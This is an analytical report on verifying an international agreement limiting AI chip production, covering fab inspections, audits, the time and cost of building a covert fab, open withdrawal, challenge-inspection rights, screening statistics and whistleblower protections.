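Inspectors would learn even less from sealed counters. A counter on the overhead track would count pods, and one on a lithography machine would count exposures. At 50 immersion exposures per wafer, a fab starting 45,000 wafers a month should make about 2.25 million exposures a month. An extra 500 wafers would add 25,000, or 1.1%. But fabs sometimes strip a badly printed layer and expose it again, and redoing 2% of exposures would add 45,000, more than the extra wafers would. The exposure counter would help mainly when inspectors could also see how many layers the fab had reprinted.

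Mask registration would control what the fab makes. The mask shop would give inspectors a cryptographic hash of each layout, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could then confirm that a mask matched its declaration without seeing the circuit. But a hash could not show that Sophgo's design resembled Huawei's, because layouts that differ even slightly have unrelated hashes. A neutral laboratory would have to compare the layouts on computers with no outside connection. Registration would also not stop a fab from using a declared mask too many times.

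Inspectors could check that the chips match the masks by taking a few finished dies to the same laboratory. The laboratory could measure their size, wiring and computing speed, and tell the other parties only whether the dies match the declaration.

Neutral auditors would connect these checks. They might come from countries without advanced fabs and agree not to work for a chipmaker for several years afterwards. Every day, the fab would give them a hash of its records, so it could not rewrite an old entry without detection. The auditors would then ask for the full histories of some pods, chosen at random. A fab starting 45,000 wafers a month fills about 1,800 pods. If it had falsified the histories of 18, checking 220 would give the auditors a 90% chance of selecting at least one of them. They would still have to compare that history with the machines' logs to detect the falsification.

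The industry already has commercial reasons to develop such records. An article from SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, describes a "digital thread" from raw wafer to finished device, with digital signatures and independent audits. Signatures can show that a record hasn't changed since it was signed, but not that it was true to begin with, so the auditors would still need physical counts.

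Chip designers have also long worried that a foundry might make extra copies of their chips. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (2020) lists this overproduction among the risks of using an untrusted fab. In split manufacturing, an untrusted foundry makes the transistors and a trusted plant adds the upper wiring, so the foundry never has the complete design. Split manufacturing would work less well against a state, because the upper wires are relatively coarse and a government that had the complete design could add them in one of its own legacy fabs.

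### Objections from the fabs

Fabs would probably object most strongly to revealing their yields. Competitors could use them to estimate costs, and customers could use them to negotiate lower prices. Auditors could keep the figures to themselves and report only whether the accounts balanced. But the other parties would want to know how many AI chips the country had made, and outsiders who also knew the number of wafers could work out the yield. Combining several companies' figures would hide each one's yield better in Taiwan or the United States than in China, where SMIC makes most of the advanced chips.

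A foundry would also object that its contracts bar it from sharing customers' designs. The agreement would have to override those contracts, but it need not expose every design. For a phone processor with a small die and no HBM connections, a hash and an occasional sample could be enough, while large dies with HBM connections would get a full comparison. The sampling would be necessary because a cheater might disguise an AI chip as several small dies.

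Most of the equipment proposed here would sit at doors, on tracks or beside the crusher, which would reduce the risk of inspectors bringing dust onto the production line or making an expensive mistake there. The inspectors' tester would need a clean area, which could be separate from the main line. Testing rejects would also cost the fab little in lost sales.

Engineers need some rejected dies, however, to cut open and learn why they failed. An inspectorate could let the fab keep a declared number under seal and collect the remains afterwards. If the fab kept 2,000 working dies a month by passing them off as rejects, they would equal 800 H100e, several times the gap that the strictest check leaves. Inspectors should therefore choose the dies, or test them before handing them over.

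Connecting a fab's records to an outside network could give hackers a way in. The auditors could instead work on site, or receive data through a link that can physically send signals only outward.

A government might still refuse access for reasons that no technical design can address, such as not wanting foreigners in a plant that also makes military chips. The parties would then have to rely on counts at the gate, which track wafers well but good dies poorly, or agree in advance on inspectors' rights of access. They should be most reluctant to accept gate counts alone at a fab with low yields. A fab that rejects 60% of its dies has far more scrap to hide good ones in than a fab that rejects 10%, and can more easily explain a sudden fall in yield.

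## Time and cost of building a secret fab

If inspectors at the declared fabs count every reject and watch the rejects being crushed, a cheater needs its own production line. The line would probably cost between one and four billion dollars, which a large state can afford, so time is the bigger obstacle. A team would need roughly 16 to 29 months to convert a legacy fab and finish its first chips, or 26 to 46 months if it built a new plant. Either line would then need about two more years to make 500,000 H100-equivalents (H100e).

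### How long real fabs take

VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, compared about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. Production started an average of 682 days after construction began. The table lists his regional averages alongside newer figures from McKinsey Global Institute's *Semiconductors etching the new map of strategic supply* and from Exyte, a construction firm that has worked on nearly 300 fabs. Semiconductor Digest reported the Exyte figures from a conference talk.

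| Region | VerWey: construction start to production | McKinsey: construction start to first production | Exyte: permits and design to first wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 days | – | – |
| South Korea | 620 days | – | – |
| Taiwan | 654 days | 12–16 months | 20 months |
| China | 701 days | 12–16 months | – |
| Europe | 690 days (with the Middle East) | 24 months | 34 months |
| United States | 736 days (all the Americas) | 24 months | 38 months |

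The columns differ partly because McKinsey leaves out permits and design, while Exyte includes them. A government that wanted a secret fab could waive its own permits, so the figures that exclude permits are more relevant. China has also become faster. Its average fell to 675 days in the 2010s, while the American average rose to 918.

A small plant would not necessarily be quicker to build than a large one. China's 32 largest fabs, which each start at least 100,000 wafers a month, took an average of 655 days to build, slightly less than the average for Chinese fabs overall.

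TSMC's first Arizona fab gives some idea of how the time needed to build a fab divides between construction and everything after it. The company broke ground in April 2021, moved in the first machines in December 2022 and began volume production in the last quarter of 2024. Construction took about 20 months, and installing the machines and getting the process to work took about two more years. TSMC blamed delays partly on a shortage of skilled installers and flew in technicians from Taiwan.

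The Japanese start-up Rapidus is a better model for a newcomer. It broke ground in September 2023, received an EUV machine in December 2024 and showed working test transistors in July 2025, but did not plan to start mass production until 2027. Rapidus had IBM's process technology and ASML's full support, which a secret team would lack.

### From an empty building to finished chips

Installers have to connect each machine to power, gases, water, vacuum and exhaust. A large modern fab has about 2,000 machines with an average of 50 connections each, according to Semiconductor Digest. A hidden fab starting 2,200 wafers per month might have 150 to 250 machines. At the same average, its installers would have to make about 7,500 to 12,500 connections, and a single leak could contaminate wafers.

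Engineers then qualify the process, which means running test wafers until every step reliably gives the right result. A wafer spends about three months in the fab, so they wait that long to learn whether a change to the first steps works in a finished chip. Four rounds in a row would take a year. They can save time by starting a new batch every week and by testing short sequences of steps separately. A team that had SMIC's exact recipe and machines would also need fewer rounds than one starting from scratch.

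The fab can start production while its yield is still poor, so low initial yield reduces early output more than it delays the first chip. If yield rose steadily from 20% to 30% over six months, the fab would lose the equivalent of one month's output at 30% yield. If yield rose steadily from 5% to 30% over a year, it would lose five months' output.

Packaging and final testing add a month or two for each batch. Building the packaging line need not add to the schedule, because the cheater could do it while the fab was still under construction.

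### Three schedules

The estimates below, in months, apply these steps to a legacy fab that already has immersion DUV machines, a new plant with immersion DUV machines, and a new plant built around Chinese EUV machines. For the new DUV plant, construction and installation together take 12 to 22 months, the range from McKinsey's shortest figure to VerWey's recent average for China. The other estimates are mostly judgement.

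| Step | Converted legacy fab | New plant, DUV | New plant, Chinese EUV | Possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and first purchases | 3–6 | 6–12 | 6–12 | Little |
| Construction or refitting | 1–3 | 8–12 | 10–18 | With installation |
| Tool delivery and installation | 4–6 | 4–10 | 10–18 | With construction and qualification |
| Process qualification | 6–12 | 6–12 | 12–24 | With installation |
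| First production batch | 3 | 3 | 3 | None |
| Packaging and testing | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–2 | None for the first batch |
| Sum | 18–32 | 28–51 | 42–77 | |
| Less half of installation | 2–3 | 2–5 | 5–9 | |
| **First finished chips** | **16–29** | **26–46** | **37–68** | |

Breakout time runs from a state's decision to cheat until it has a strategically significant quantity of finished chips. The earlier estimates of what monitoring might miss ranged from 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents. A fab processing 2,200 wafers per month would produce the first 10,000 in one or two months, even at a low starting yield. Reaching 500,000 would take 24 months at a 30% yield, plus the one to five months lost while yield improved.

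| Breakout time in months | Converted legacy fab | New plant, DUV | New plant, Chinese EUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 10,000 H100e | 17–31 | 27–48 | 38–70 |
| To 500,000 H100e | 41–58 | 51–75 | 62–97 |

The EUV column assumes that a Chinese machine fast enough for production already exists, but there may not be one before the mid-2030s. It also assumes dies no better than the Ascend 910C's. If the EUV plant could make dies equal to an H100's at the same 30% yield, it would produce 500,000 H100e in about 12 months instead of 24, and the range would fall to 50–85 months.

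A cheater could also build a larger production line. Doubling capacity to 4,400 wafers per month would let it reach 500,000 H100-equivalents about a year sooner, but it would have to hide more purchases and staff.

Converting an existing fab looks like the most attractive option, and Huawei's early choices fit this. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions*, the company acquired fabs from two chipmakers, JHICC and Qingdao Si'En, while also helping to build new ones.

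### What a secret fab would cost

McGuire told Congress that equipment makes up 70% to 80% of the capital cost of an advanced fab. Two other estimates are consistent with this. VerWey puts the building's share at 20% to 40%, and according to Exyte, a large fab costs more than $20 billion, including $4 billion to $6 billion for the building and its utilities.

Location affects the cost of the building much more than the cost of the machines. McKinsey estimates that construction costs at least twice as much in the United States and Europe as in Taiwan, while machines cost about the same everywhere. If the building makes up a fifth of the total cost, doubling the building's cost would raise the total by 20%. Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* gives the same difference between the West and Asia.

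If Exyte's 2,000 machines cost about $15 billion, the average machine costs $7.5 million. Making 2,200 wafers a month with a 1,000-step process requires 2.2 million wafer passes a month. A machine that handles 50 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time can do 29,200 passes a month, so about 75 machines would be enough if each could do any job. Each machine does only certain jobs, so the fab needs at least one of every kind, and spares for those that break down often, which is why the estimate is 150 to 250 machines.

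| Cost in billions of dollars | Converted legacy fab | New plant, DUV | New plant, Chinese EUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and utilities | 0.05–0.1 | 0.3–0.8 | 0.5–1.5 |
| Machines | 0.3–0.75 | 1.1–1.9 | 3.1–5.9 |
| Process qualification | 0.1–0.2 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.2–0.5 |
| Packaging line | 0.1–0.3 | 0.1–0.3 | 0.1–0.3 |
| Two years of operation | 0.25–0.4 | 0.25–0.4 | 0.3–0.6 |
| **Total** | **0.8–1.8** | **1.9–3.6** | **4.2–8.8** |

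The conversion column includes an assumed 40 to 100 extra machines, mostly for etching, deposition and inspection. The EUV column adds four slow Chinese scanners at a guessed $0.5 billion to $1 billion each. ASML's EUV machines cost $150 million to $400 million each, according to Fedasiuk and Torres, but ASML spreads its costs over hundreds of machines. The EUV column excludes the cost of developing the scanner.

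There is a rough check on the middle column. In 2020 TSMC announced that its Arizona fab would start 20,000 wafers a month and cost $12 billion. Scaling that down in proportion gives $1.3 billion for 2,200 wpm. But the cost of industrial plants usually falls more slowly than their output, and a common engineering rule is to raise the ratio of outputs to the power of 0.6:

cost = $12 billion × (2,200 / 20,000)^0.6 ≈ $3.2 billion

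This is somewhat above the table's $1.4 billion to $2.7 billion for building and machines. TSMC was planning a more advanced process with EUV, so the two methods agree reasonably well. By the 0.6 rule, the small plant costs about 2.4 times as much per wafer.

Small plants are expensive for their output because they can't scale down their equipment and staff in proportion. An implanter used two hours a day costs as much as one that runs all day, and the plant has to staff its night shifts regardless of how much it produces. These economies of scale have also reduced the number of chipmakers. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, counted 94 companies that could make 180 nm chips or planned to, but only three for 5 nm.

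A state might still find the price acceptable. If the new DUV plant had to recover its whole cost in two years, each wafer would cost $35,000 to $68,000, several times what TSMC charges for a 7 nm wafer. But the processors would cost only $3,800 to $7,200 per H100e. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, largely because Nvidia's price includes memory and a large profit. The total is also small compared with what China already spends. Khan and Flynn report that SMIC alone received nearly $6 billion in state support between 2014 and 2018, equal to more than 40% of its revenue.

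Memory could cost more than the fab. Five million HBM stacks at $500 each would cost $2.5 billion. At the $4,000 a Shenzhen broker quoted for HBM3E this year, they would cost $20 billion, although the 910C uses older, cheaper memory.

### The people it would need

TSMC expected its Arizona fab to employ about 1,600 people to make 20,000 wafers per month (wpm). Its joint venture in Kumamoto, Japan, planned 1,700 jobs to make 55,000 wpm of older chips. Staff numbers therefore depend only loosely on output, and a plant making 2,200 wpm would need far more than a tenth of Arizona's workforce.

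Filling one job around the clock takes about five people, so a hidden fab with 40 such jobs, from lithography maintenance to gas safety, would need 200 people for them. It would also need 150 to 300 engineers to work on the process, yield and equipment, and packaging and testing might take another 100 to 200 people. The total would be roughly 450 to 700, of whom perhaps 200 would need years of experience with advanced chips.

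Building the plant would involve more people, though most would know less about its purpose. Exyte's large fabs take 30 to 40 million hours of work to build. Scaled by cleanroom area, that comes to about 2 to 5 million hours for the hidden plant, or 900 to 2,400 people working for a year. Managers could tell the workers they were building a display factory.

Experienced engineers are harder to replace. IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* lists talent and know-how separately from written knowledge, which a company can license, reverse-engineer or steal. SMIC reached 14 nm with the help of perhaps a thousand engineers hired away from Taiwan, according to Khan and Flynn. China now has many more people with the right experience, but CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that if foreign companies stopped servicing China's lithography machines, Beijing would have to divide a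 limited pool of specialists between keeping old machines running and developing new ones. A hidden fab would need people from the same pool.

Two hundred people leaving SMIC would be about 1% of its workforce, which is easy to explain as normal turnover. Their skills would be more revealing, because a fab rarely loses several lithography, etching and yield engineers from the same process within a few months unless somebody is assembling a team. Inspectors with access to staff lists could ask where those engineers had gone and request interviews.

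Engineers who disappear from conferences, patents and professional networks could also raise suspicion. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb. Foreign governments have another chance to notice when a project recruits abroad. After Reuters revealed that former ASML engineers had built China's EUV prototype, Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) reported that one China watcher suggested this was a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities.

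Scher and Thiergart think that covertly building a chip supply chain would be very difficult, and that whistleblower programmes and international rules might be enough to detect it. Whether they are right depends on how likely each person is to talk. If n people work on a project for t years, and each has an independent chance p per year of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

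If 600 people work on a secret fab for three years and each has a one in a thousand chance per year of leaking, the probability of at least one leak is 83%. If each person's yearly chance is one in ten thousand, the probability is only 16%. Nobody knows the true yearly chance, and it would be lower in a state that punished leaks severely and told most workers a cover story. This calculation supports protecting and rewarding informants, but not relying on them alone.

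### The detection window

The detection window is the time that the other parties have left to respond:

detection window = breakout time − time until they recognise and confirm the evidence

The best available data on detection delays comes from Huawei's plants at Guanlan. The first public warning came about 12 months after construction began, and a detailed, illustrated account came after about 36. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei costruisce fabbriche segrete di chip per combattere le sanzioni statunitensi* reports that two of the three plants were complete in 2024, so the detailed account came after those two were finished. In the table, breakout and detection times are both counted from the start of construction or refitting, which leaves out the months of planning. A negative window means the chips would exist before confirmation.

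| Window in months | Converted legacy fab | New plant, DUV | New plant, Chinese EUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100e, after a warning at 12 months | 26–40 | 33–51 | 44–73 |
| 500,000 H100e, after confirmation at 36 months | 2–16 | 9–27 | 20–49 |
| 10,000 H100e, after a warning at 12 months | 2–13 | 9–24 | 20–46 |
| 10,000 H100e, after confirmation at 36 months | −22 to −11 | −15 to 0 | −4 to 22 |

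If the parties could act on the first warning, they would have at least two years before a cheater reached 500,000 H100e. They might have only two months if they waited for proof and the cheater was using a converted fab. The agreement's rules on what evidence justifies an inspection therefore matter as much as how soon the evidence appears.

Governments may recognise a plant before the public does. Tom's Hardware notes that two companies in Huawei's alleged network, JHICC and PengXinWei, were already on the American blacklist when the trade group's warning became public in August 2023. Washington evidently had concerns about them, but the blacklisting does not show that officials knew of Huawei's role.

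A converted fab would probably take longer to detect than Guanlan did, because refitting an old building gives satellites and neighbours little to see. SMIC's 7 nm chips were discovered in products on sale, such as the 2023 Huawei phone that drew attention in American security circles, according to CSIS's *Chip Race, China Gives Huawei Steering Wheel*, but a hidden fab would sell nothing. Regular inspections of legacy fabs could partly make up for these missing clues. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggests comparing a declared fab with its design drawings to find secret rooms, and searching it for undeclared machines.

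The EUV plant may be easier to detect than the table implies. Reuters reported on the Shenzhen prototype several years before anyone expects it to make chips, so the other parties would probably start looking for a fab before construction began.

### Open withdrawal

Instead of building a secret fab, a state that wants chips quickly can leave the agreement, expel the inspectors and use the fabs it has already declared. North Korea did this with its nuclear programme. It expelled inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, and used plutonium from its declared Yongbyon site for a weapon that it tested in 2006.

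Chip breakout would be much faster than any of the hidden cases. If SMIC switched 45,000 wpm of 7 nm capacity to Ascend dies at a 30% yield, it would make about 430,000 H100e of processors a month. At 20,000 wpm, the upper end of Nikkei's lower estimate, it would make 190,000. The first wafers would take three months in the fab and another month or two in packaging, so the state would have 500,000 H100e after about five to eight months. Wafers already in process when the state withdrew would shorten that time.

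The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could greatly slow a withdrawing state's production of AI chips. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make two million HBM stacks a year, which is enough for only 200,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) at ten stacks each. At that rate, a state with no memory stockpile would need two and a half years to reach 500,000 H100e. The parties therefore have good reason to limit memory stocks and HBM capacity as well as processor fabs.

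Inspections do little to lengthen this breakout time. They give the parties an accurate account of the chips, machines and materials the state has when it withdraws, which helps them plan a response. Inspections provide no new information after the inspectors leave, but limits on equipment still restrict production, because a fab cannot process more wafers than its machines allow. A year of full production would yield about 2.3 million H100e at 20,000 wpm and 11.5 million at the 100,000 wpm that China wants to reach within one to two years.

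The limits would also have to cover legacy fabs. Many of these fabs already have suitable immersion machines, and a state that no longer had to hide its work could convert several at once. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend tracking chipmaking equipment to guard against covert fabs, but a cap on capable machines would help at least as much against withdrawal as against covert fabs.

The remaining parties could stop selling parts and servicing machines the day a state left, but it is uncertain how soon this would slow the state's chip production. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that if the United States cut off all equipment and service containing American technology, Chinese fabs would be severely handicapped or even inoperable within six months. Khan and Flynn expected existing machines to wear out gradually. Even on the six-month estimate, which comes from analysts who favour strict controls,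 a state would have time to make a large part of its first 500,000 H100e, and a stockpile of spare parts would give it longer.

Domestic toolmaking also weakens this response. In November 2025, McGuire estimated that a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably make chips no finer than 90 nm. If Aishengna's immersion scanner performs as reported, that estimate is out of date for lithography. Once Chinese companies can supply every machine in a 7 nm line, a state that withdraws can repair its fabs and build new ones. Its starting capacity will then be small only if a limit on its own toolmakers was agreed and enforced before it withdrew.

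## Inspection rights and combining the evidence

Secret cheating is harder to identify than open withdrawal because other parties may see only hints, such as an odd order of photoresist or a rumour about missing engineers. To act on a hint before the detection window closes, they need the right to enter buildings that the suspected state has never declared. Published proposals differ on who would have this right, and under the most detailed one, either China or the United States could block an inspection of its own territory.

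### What the proposals would allow

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker describes most directly how to look for an undeclared fab. Governments would use satellites to watch for construction, and inspectors would monitor the sales of fab suppliers. A challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, would settle doubts about a particular building. Baker counts at least five layers of defence against hidden chips, but some are for finding the data center that uses the chips, not the fab.

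Wasil and colleagues propose that fab inspectors identify the lithography machines and sample half-finished chips. They mention challenge inspections only for data centers. Scher and Thiergart focus on tracking chips, and also recommend whistleblower programmes and interviews to check claims about chip production. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deals mainly with the computing inside data centers. It distinguishes methods a state can use alone, such as satellites, from those that need the other side's cooperation. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, proposes a new body modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

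| Proposal | What states declare or share | Who inspects | If someone suspects an undeclared site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | AI chips and the machines that make them | An international organisation | Challenge inspection |
| Wasil and colleagues | Depends on the agreement | National or international inspectors | Satellites, customs and financial data, whistleblowers |
| Scher and Thiergart | AI chips and their locations | International inspectors | Whistleblowers and interviews |
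| Harack and colleagues | Mainly data center computing | States directly, or an institution | Satellites and intelligence |
| Scher and colleagues | Chip clusters; chip production is monitored | A technical body, with the US and China | Challenge inspection, if the council agrees |
| AMC Insights | Data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use | A body modelled on the OPCW | Inspection, sometimes triggered automatically |

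The MIRI draft has the most detailed procedure. A party with a concern notifies the suspected party, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain. The concerned party can also request a challenge inspection. If the executive council approves, the suspected party must open the site within 24 hours, and officials from another party may search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. Each party would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year.

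However, the council approves inspections only by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The inspected state must also approve the members of the inspection team. This procedure could work for inspecting a smaller state, but China, which has the most experience making AI chips without EUV, sits on the council. Scher and colleagues also expect the two powers to use their own intelligence services to monitor each other, but those services can't give inspectors access to a site.

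Negotiators could remove the veto by giving each council member a fixed number of inspections a year that nobody may refuse. The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) used yearly quotas of 10 to 28 inspections in their missile treaties, according to Baker, though only for declared sites.

### Two precedents for inspecting undeclared sites

Ordinary nuclear safeguards agreements cover known facilities. After Iraq came close to building a bomb using secret facilities, governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, which over half of the non-nuclear-weapon states have adopted. The protocol lets IAEA inspectors visit a wide range of nuclear-related places with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for other buildings on a site they are already inspecting.

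Inspectors may also go to any other location in the country, but they must take swabs there first. They may look around and measure radiation only if the swabs don't settle the question. If the state can't provide access, it must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the agency at a neighbouring location or by other means.

The IAEA typically uses these powers more than a hundred times a year. They work less well against a reluctant government. In January 2020 the agency asked to visit two undeclared sites in Iran, and Iran refused until late August. The inspectors still found uranium particles, because the particles last for years. But in seven months, the operator of a hidden fab could remove every machine and turn the building into a warehouse.

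On paper, the Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors stronger rights. Any member can request an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the suspected state has no right to refuse. The convention's 41-member council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The suspected state can still keep inspectors outside the perimeter fence for up to 108 hours after they enter the country, and can cover equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons.

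No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Britain blamed Russia for the Novichok attack in Salisbury and asked the OPCW to analyse samples, but it did not demand an inspection in Russia. A challenge is a public accusation, and the accuser looks foolish if inspectors find nothing. AMC Insights argues that states don't use the right when a great power backs the violator. Under its proposal, an anomaly in the monitoring data would trigger an inspection, so no state would have to accuse another.

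Automatic triggers for inspection suit data centers better than fabs, because a small fab's purchases barely show in national figures. Routine visits look more promising for fabs. If inspectors visited every legacy fab and a random selection of other plausible factories each year, a visit would not imply an accusation. Inspectors could then add a suspected site to the list without saying why.

Chip inspectors would also need different powers from nuclear inspectors. Swab samples would not tell them anything useful, so they would have to start by looking inside the building. Anyone with experience would recognise a fab from its perforated floor and lithography machines. But to distinguish 7 nm production from 28 nm, inspectors would need to take wafers from several stages of the line and have a neutral laboratory measure the wires. They would also need to check machines against a registry,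 copy machine logs, and interview staff without a manager present.

A lithography machine takes days to remove, so 24 hours' notice is short enough for inspecting a building that should not contain one. A legacy fab is harder to inspect because its machines can stay, and the operator only has to remove the illicit wafers and masks. A hidden line starting 2,200 wafers per month has about 6,600 in process at once. These would fill 264 pods, which one large lorry could probably carry, so inspectors need the right to search departing vehicles. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable, the operator might have four or five days to remove the evidence.

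### Why one signal is not enough

Inspectors need some way to decide which buildings to visit. Suppose a country has 200 factories that could plausibly hide a fab, and one of them does. A screening test, perhaps based on satellite images, flags a real hidden fab 90% of the time and wrongly flags 5% of innocent factories. The expected number of flags is

0.9 + 199 × 0.05 ≈ 11

and the chance that any one flag is right is 0.9 / 10.85, or about 8%. A second independent test of the same quality would clear most of the innocent sites. The chance that a site is the fab if it fails both tests is

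0.9² / (0.9² + 199 × 0.05²) ≈ 62%

The drawback is that a real fab would fail both tests only 81% of the time, so nearly one in five would escape.

| Evidence against a site | Innocent sites flagged | Chance of flagging the fab | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 10 | 90% | 8% |
| Two independent tests | 0.5 | 81% | 62% |
| Three independent tests | 0.02 | 73% | 97% |
| Two tests with shared errors | 4 | 81% | 17% |
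| Two independent tests, plus 20 decoys | 20.5 | 81% | 4% |

These figures also assume that a hidden fab exists. If the parties think there is a one in ten chance of that, two failed tests raise the probability that a particular site is the fab to just 14%.

In practice, tests often flag the same innocent factories, because one legitimate activity can affect several tests. A memory maker trying out a new process might draw more electricity, buy more photoresist and hire lithography engineers, and so fail three tests. The fourth row assumes that 40% of the innocent sites that fail the first test also fail the second, which makes failing both only about twice as convincing as failing one.

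A government can also deliberately make the test results correlated. It could disguise its fab as a display factory, which would explain the cleanroom, the gases and the power use together, so the fab would probably pass every test or none. It could also set up decoys, such as twenty ordinary factories with unusual purchases and extra guards. These would make a flag almost useless, and inspecting them would use up the whole yearly quota in the MIRI draft.

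False alarms happen without decoys too. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building a nuclear facility inside a mountain at Kumchang-ri. After months of negotiation and an offer of food aid, an American team entered the site in May 1999 and found empty tunnels.

Weak signals are much more useful if inspections are easy to carry out. An 8% chance that a particular factory is the fab is a poor basis for accusing a government, but inspectors who visited all 11 flagged factories would have a 90% chance of reaching the fab and would stay within a quota of 20 inspections. Baker compares this approach to screening for a disease, in which doctors run a cheap test on everyone and a precise one on the few who test positive.

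### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Human sources tend to make different mistakes from satellites and purchase records, so they are especially valuable in combination with them. Suppose, for illustration, that a real hidden fab has a 20% chance of being reported by an insider, and any given innocent factory has a 0.1% chance of being falsely reported. A report alone would then be right about half the time, and a report about a factory that had also failed the satellite test would be right 95% of the time. But no insider would report four out of five hidden fabs, and an inspectorate cannot arrange for a report.

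Nuclear inspectors have relied heavily on tips from intelligence agencies. Baker counts four countries in which the IAEA investigated what turned out to be secret nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly or entirely on such tips. In Iraq, it had exceptional powers after the Gulf War. Inspections were still useful in these cases because other governments are more likely to believe an international agency than a rival's spies. But intelligence can reach inspectors too late. Western agencies told the IAEA about Syria's reactor only after Israel had bombed it.

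IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the other side's cooperation. But agencies often refuse to reveal how they know something, as in the dispute over ASML's supposedly missing machine.

A claim with several sources can also have little reliable evidence behind it. In February 2003 Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that four sources had described mobile biological weapons laboratories in Iraq. The main source, an Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball, had invented his story, and American military intelligence had already labelled another a fabricator.

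Genuine whistleblowers take serious risks. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear plant, gave photographs of it to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him before the story appeared, and he spent 18 years in prison. To reduce such risks, the MIRI draft would ban retaliation, cancel secrecy contracts and offer asylum to informants and their families. IAEA safeguards do not explicitly include such protections.

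A clause in the draft could undo much of this by requiring the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered, even though the body must also protect informants' identities. Read literally, the clause would require the body to send Beijing a report from an engineer in Shenzhen, and officials there might work out who wrote it from the details. The drafters should explicitly exempt informants' reports or let engineers report directly to a foreign government.

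Money might persuade more people to come forward. Wasil and colleagues point to an American financial regulator that pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people shared $83 million after exposing misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch. Scher and colleagues warn that governments may see such rewards as paying their citizens to defect.

A state could also stop its engineers from contacting anyone. Regular private interviews would help, because an engineer does not attract suspicion by speaking to inspectors when everyone else does too. Interviews at declared fabs would not reach the staff of a hidden one, but former colleagues may know who left and what they were good at. The state could coach the interviewees, though it would have to coach a lot of people.

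### Would states grant the access?

Most of this depends on governments letting foreigners into places they consider sensitive. Optimists expect governments to allow this if they sign a serious agreement. Scher and Thiergart assume substantial political will, and argue that physical access can often make up for verification technology that does not exist yet. MIRI's *Summary* of their work adds that inspections of data centers could begin almost immediately. There is some logic to the optimists' expectation, because a government would accept strict limits on AI only if it thought the alternative threatened its survival, and letting foreigners into a cleanroom would then seem a minor concession.

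Critics think inspection access is the least plausible part of the plan. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* notes that the scenario gives its own plan only a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and the agreement a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman thinks inspections can show whether a state is keeping an agreement but can't make the agreement attractive. He expects that China would want access to American research and time to catch up, which the United States would probably refuse, and that China would see a deal preserving the American lead as containment.

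Friedman also doubts that China's political system could tolerate independent audits and honest disclosure of military work. Even a "trustless" system would require each side to trust the inspectors and the initial declarations, and to trust the other side not to use inspections for spying. The fear of spying is reasonable, because American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government.

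The optimists' argument is about what states would accept after signing, so it could be right even if states are unlikely to sign. But Friedman's objection also applies after signing, because a government that welcomed inspectors when it was alarmed may lose interest as leaders change and the alarm fades. The optimists are also less certain about cheating than the scenario's precise numbers suggest. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

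History gives some support to both sides. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, reports that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer left underground tests legal, partly because these were hard to detect. The Soviet Union also rejected inspections in the missile talks that ended in 1972 because it feared espionage.

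Fifteen years later, the Soviet Union signed a treaty that let American inspectors live beside a missile plant. Harack and colleagues credit new methods of verifying missiles with helping to make that treaty possible. The change of leadership in Moscow probably mattered at least as much. Governments negotiating a chip agreement may not be able to wait 15 years for similar access.

The optimists also have a partial answer on trust, which is that a declaration can be useful even if inspectors don't believe it, because a state that lies in detail can contradict itself. According to an IAEA report that Baker quotes, Syria said it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration.

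Other countries would have to agree too. Friedman stresses that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have their own interests and leverage. Taiwan is the most awkward case because TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips there, but Beijing does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspectors through an arrangement with the IAEA and the United States. That precedent is encouraging, but Taiwan's nuclear industry was never as valuable as TSMC is.

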